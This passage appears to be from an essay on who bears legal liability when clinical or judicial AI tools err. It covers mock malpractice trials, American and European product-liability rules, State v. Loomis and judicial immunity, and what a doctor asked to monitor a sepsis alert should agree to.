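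The driver of the Uber test car is a common example. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with the victim's family. But she wasn't blameless. The doctor in the third row of the table fits the metaphor better, at least for the alert, because he couldn't see that it had lost the blood results and couldn't have restored them.

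Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame doctors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently viewed doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. It also describes simulated malpractice trials in which a radiologist missed a serious condition on a CT scan. When AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the condition.

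Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist once they knew how often the AI was wrong. This gives users a personal interest in good monitoring. A nurse who dismissed an alert looks careless if jurors assume that alerts are nearly always right, and less so if the hospital can show that four in five are false. The simulated trials show a risk for doctors who override a tool, even with good reasons, but we can't predict from them how often real patients would win.

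### What doctors fear and what patients have sued over

Fear of liability can also discourage doctors from reporting faults. *It's still 100% on me* reports interviews with 19 American doctors about an imaginary tool that recommended drugs and doses. The doctors wanted to warn colleagues about its mistakes, but some worried that a lawyer could use their feedback as evidence. One also feared becoming liable for failing to catch errors, and said, "That's not my job." This doctor would have emailed the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback button.

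The doctors felt safer if they could consult a specialist and record the advice, or show that they had followed a professional guideline. One had testified in a case where a doctor took a colleague's advice, departed from the guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The doctor who testified expected courts to treat an AI tool's advice the same way.

A hospital could reassure its staff by telling them that reporting a fault doesn't make them responsible for fixing it. US federal law also keeps some patient-safety reports out of lawsuits, so the hospital should ask its lawyers whether its reporting system qualifies. The 22 professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) would trust AI only if it was clear who was accountable.

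*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examined 12 American legal cases and 19 other reported harms, and found no claims against doctors for decisions they made with an AI tool. Most of the legal cases concerned insurers that had refused to pay for care or states that had cut benefits. Patients often had to go to court because the tool's output had overridden their doctor's decision.

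Mansi and Riedl searched public databases, which may not include private settlements or ordinary malpractice claims in which nobody noticed the software's role, so their results don't prove that doctors are safe from liability. Still, a doctor who worries only about her own liability may overlook the tools that have led to most of the lawsuits.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

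American malpractice law varies by state, but a patient generally has to prove that a doctor fell below the profession's standard of care and so caused harm. A doctor is not automatically negligent for following an AI tool or for overriding it. Courts have set few precedents on what the standard requires when the doctor and the tool disagree.

A patient may be able to sue the developer under product liability law, which can hold a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A developer can also argue that it warned the doctor, who was responsible for the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final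 medical decisions to doctors.

That outcome is a good reason for hospitals to read licences before they buy, because a promise to keep a doctor in the loop can protect the developer in court even if the doctor could not have discovered the fault.

In other cases, courts are deciding how much developers must reveal. Two patients had strokes after sinus operations in which surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system with AI features, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. One patient claims TruDi misreported the position of the surgeon's instruments. The manufacturer, Acclarent, denies the claims, and its owner says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over redacted documents. The court didn't decide what caused the injuries, but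 patients who can't see a company's test results will find it hard to prove a design flaw.

### Liability in Europe

The European Union has no common malpractice law, so national rules determine whether a doctor was negligent. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

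Under the directive, a developer can't limit its liability to an injured patient by contract, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not protect it from such a claim. The rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after the deadline, so older alerts remain under the old law. A hospital that builds its own tool, or substantially modifies someone else's, can count as the manufacturer. A hospital that rewrites a supplier's software could therefore face claims even if it had been careful.

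The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but later withdrew it. Patients who blame a hospital's poor monitoring rather than a defective product must still rely on national law.

Berz (2026) writes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor in England isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice and that opinion has a logical basis. She argues that a tool's better average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige doctors to follow it. Their institution must first have validated and endorsed it, and they need enough information to judge its individual outputs. She also argues that judges may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose evidence within its control. A hospital that deleted its alert logs could therefore be worse off in court than one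 that kept them.

The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, is less confident that English law will protect them. It warned in 2026 that doctors could bear full liability for an AI system's mistakes, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026). It wants the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share the liability.

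### Does more conversation make blame harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that using an AI tool involves an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a result was reached and attributing responsibility for it. A long exchange between a person and the tool is easier to explain than a single output, because the tool's questions offer clues to its reasoning. But each answer influences what follows, so the person's contribution becomes hard to separate from the tool's. When a doctor merely accepts or rejects a finished recommendation, her part is obvious, but the tool's reasoning stays hidden.

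Suppose a doctor discusses a patient with a chatbot. She wrongly types that he has no fever, the chatbot never asks whether he is confused, and they settle on a viral infection. An investigator could rerun the conversation 100 times with her original answers and 100 times with the fever corrected. If the chatbot suggests sepsis in 15 of the original runs and 80 of the corrected ones, her mistake made a large difference. If adding a question about confusion has a similar effect, the developer's omission mattered too, and a court can hold two parties liable for the same harm.

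This test needs the full transcript and the same version of the model. It also can't show what the doctor would have typed if the chatbot had asked better questions, so some uncertainty would remain, though good records can reduce it.

Responsibility in simpler arrangements may also be less clear than it seems. In the sepsis case, anyone can see which nurse dismissed the alert, but not who set the threshold or left her untrained. A simple arrangement makes it easy to name the last person who acted, but that person may not be the most responsible, and Chiodo and colleagues warn against making them a scapegoat.

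### State v. Loomis

After a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited his scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the tool's accuracy because its method was secret, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

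The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the scores as long as the scores weren't the determining factor in the sentence. Reports containing the scores also had to warn of the tool's limits, such as its secret method and doubts about whether it overstated the risk posed by minority defendants. The court expected judges to use their discretion when weighing each score.

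This assumes that a judge can tell when a score is wrong, and by how much. Sometimes she can. If the defendant has completed drug treatment that wasn't included in his score, she has a reason to think he is less of a risk than the score suggests. But when she is warned that scores may be too high for some groups, she still can't tell whether this defendant's 8 should be a 6 or a 7, and working that out is a job for an analyst. The ruling also required the warning to state that such tools need constant monitoring, but it didn't assign that work to anyone.

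Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The later trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives the majority only limited support. The judge there did better than a score other than COMPAS, but seeing that score didn't measurably improve the judge's accuracy.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under that approach, a court would look at how much the score influenced the outcome, even if a person signed off on it.

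### Appeal, immunity and discipline

A defendant can appeal against a ruling but generally can't sue the judge for making a mistake. American judges have immunity from damages for their judicial acts, so that they can decide cases without fear of lawsuits. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity even to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without her knowledge.

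A judge who helps to run an AI tool could face more legal risk than one who only uses it, because lifecycle duties may have less immunity than deciding cases. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court denied absolute immunity to a judge who had dismissed a probation officer, because that was an administrative decision. Choosing a supplier for a risk score or ignoring a monitoring report might also count as administrative. Writing the table of recommendations looks more like making court rules, for which judges can have a separate immunity.

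Suing the developer may not work either. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a New Jersey court released a man who allegedly killed her son days later. A federal appeals court ruled that the assessment wasn't a product under the state's product liability law. Because the judge is immune, victims like her may have nobody to sue.

An appeal can correct a miscalculated score and get the defendant a new hearing, but he may spend weeks in jail first. Other defendants benefit only if the ruling changes the law or somebody checks their cases for the same mistake. Courts should therefore send successful appeals involving a score to the panel that monitors it.

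Judges are disciplined for misconduct, and an incorrect ruling usually isn't misconduct. The American federal system dismisses complaints that merely dispute a judge's decision. But the American Bar Association's model code of conduct requires competence, diligence and proper supervision of staff. A judge who repeatedly issued AI drafts without checking them could face discipline, while one who followed an inaccurate score in good faith probably wouldn't. A licensing board can also discipline a careless doctor, even if no patient sues.

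### Accepting a duty without the means to carry it out

Suppose a hospital asks an intensive care doctor to monitor its sepsis alert but gives her no extra time, no power to suspend it and no indemnity (a promise to cover her legal costs and any damages). She still has good reasons to accept. If she refuses, patients may rely on an alert that nobody monitors. Even half an hour a month might be enough to notice that blood results had stopped arriving, and she could use what she finds to argue for more time. A judge who refuses similar work may leave the pretrial agency in full control of the score.

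But once her name is on the policy, the hospital may believe the problem is solved and put off paying for proper monitoring. Colleagues may trust the alert more because they think she is watching it. If the alert fails, she is an obvious person to blame, although she couldn't have switched it off.

The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended, Bettelheim reports. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the association would hold organisations such as hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, without which injured patients might win a claim and still receive nothing. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the association also assigns responsibilities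 to doctors.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each side is partly right about what the other could do better, but would also save money if the other did the work.

Indemnity may make a doctor less careful, because she risks none of her own money. This seems a minor concern, since she could still lose her reputation or her licence, and the hospital can exclude reckless conduct from the indemnity. She should also check her malpractice insurance, which may cover treating patients but not managing software.

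She has stronger reasons to refuse the title than to refuse all of the work. She could agree to read the monthly figures and report problems, while the policy makes the medical director responsible for deciding whether to suspend the alert. She would need access to the data and a few paid hours, but no power over the whole hospital. If the hospital wants her to answer for the alert's safety, it should first give her the power to suspend it, enough time to monitor it and a written indemnity. A judge in a similar position can also refuse the title but accept some of the work, and can give the score no weight in her own cases until someone has tested it.
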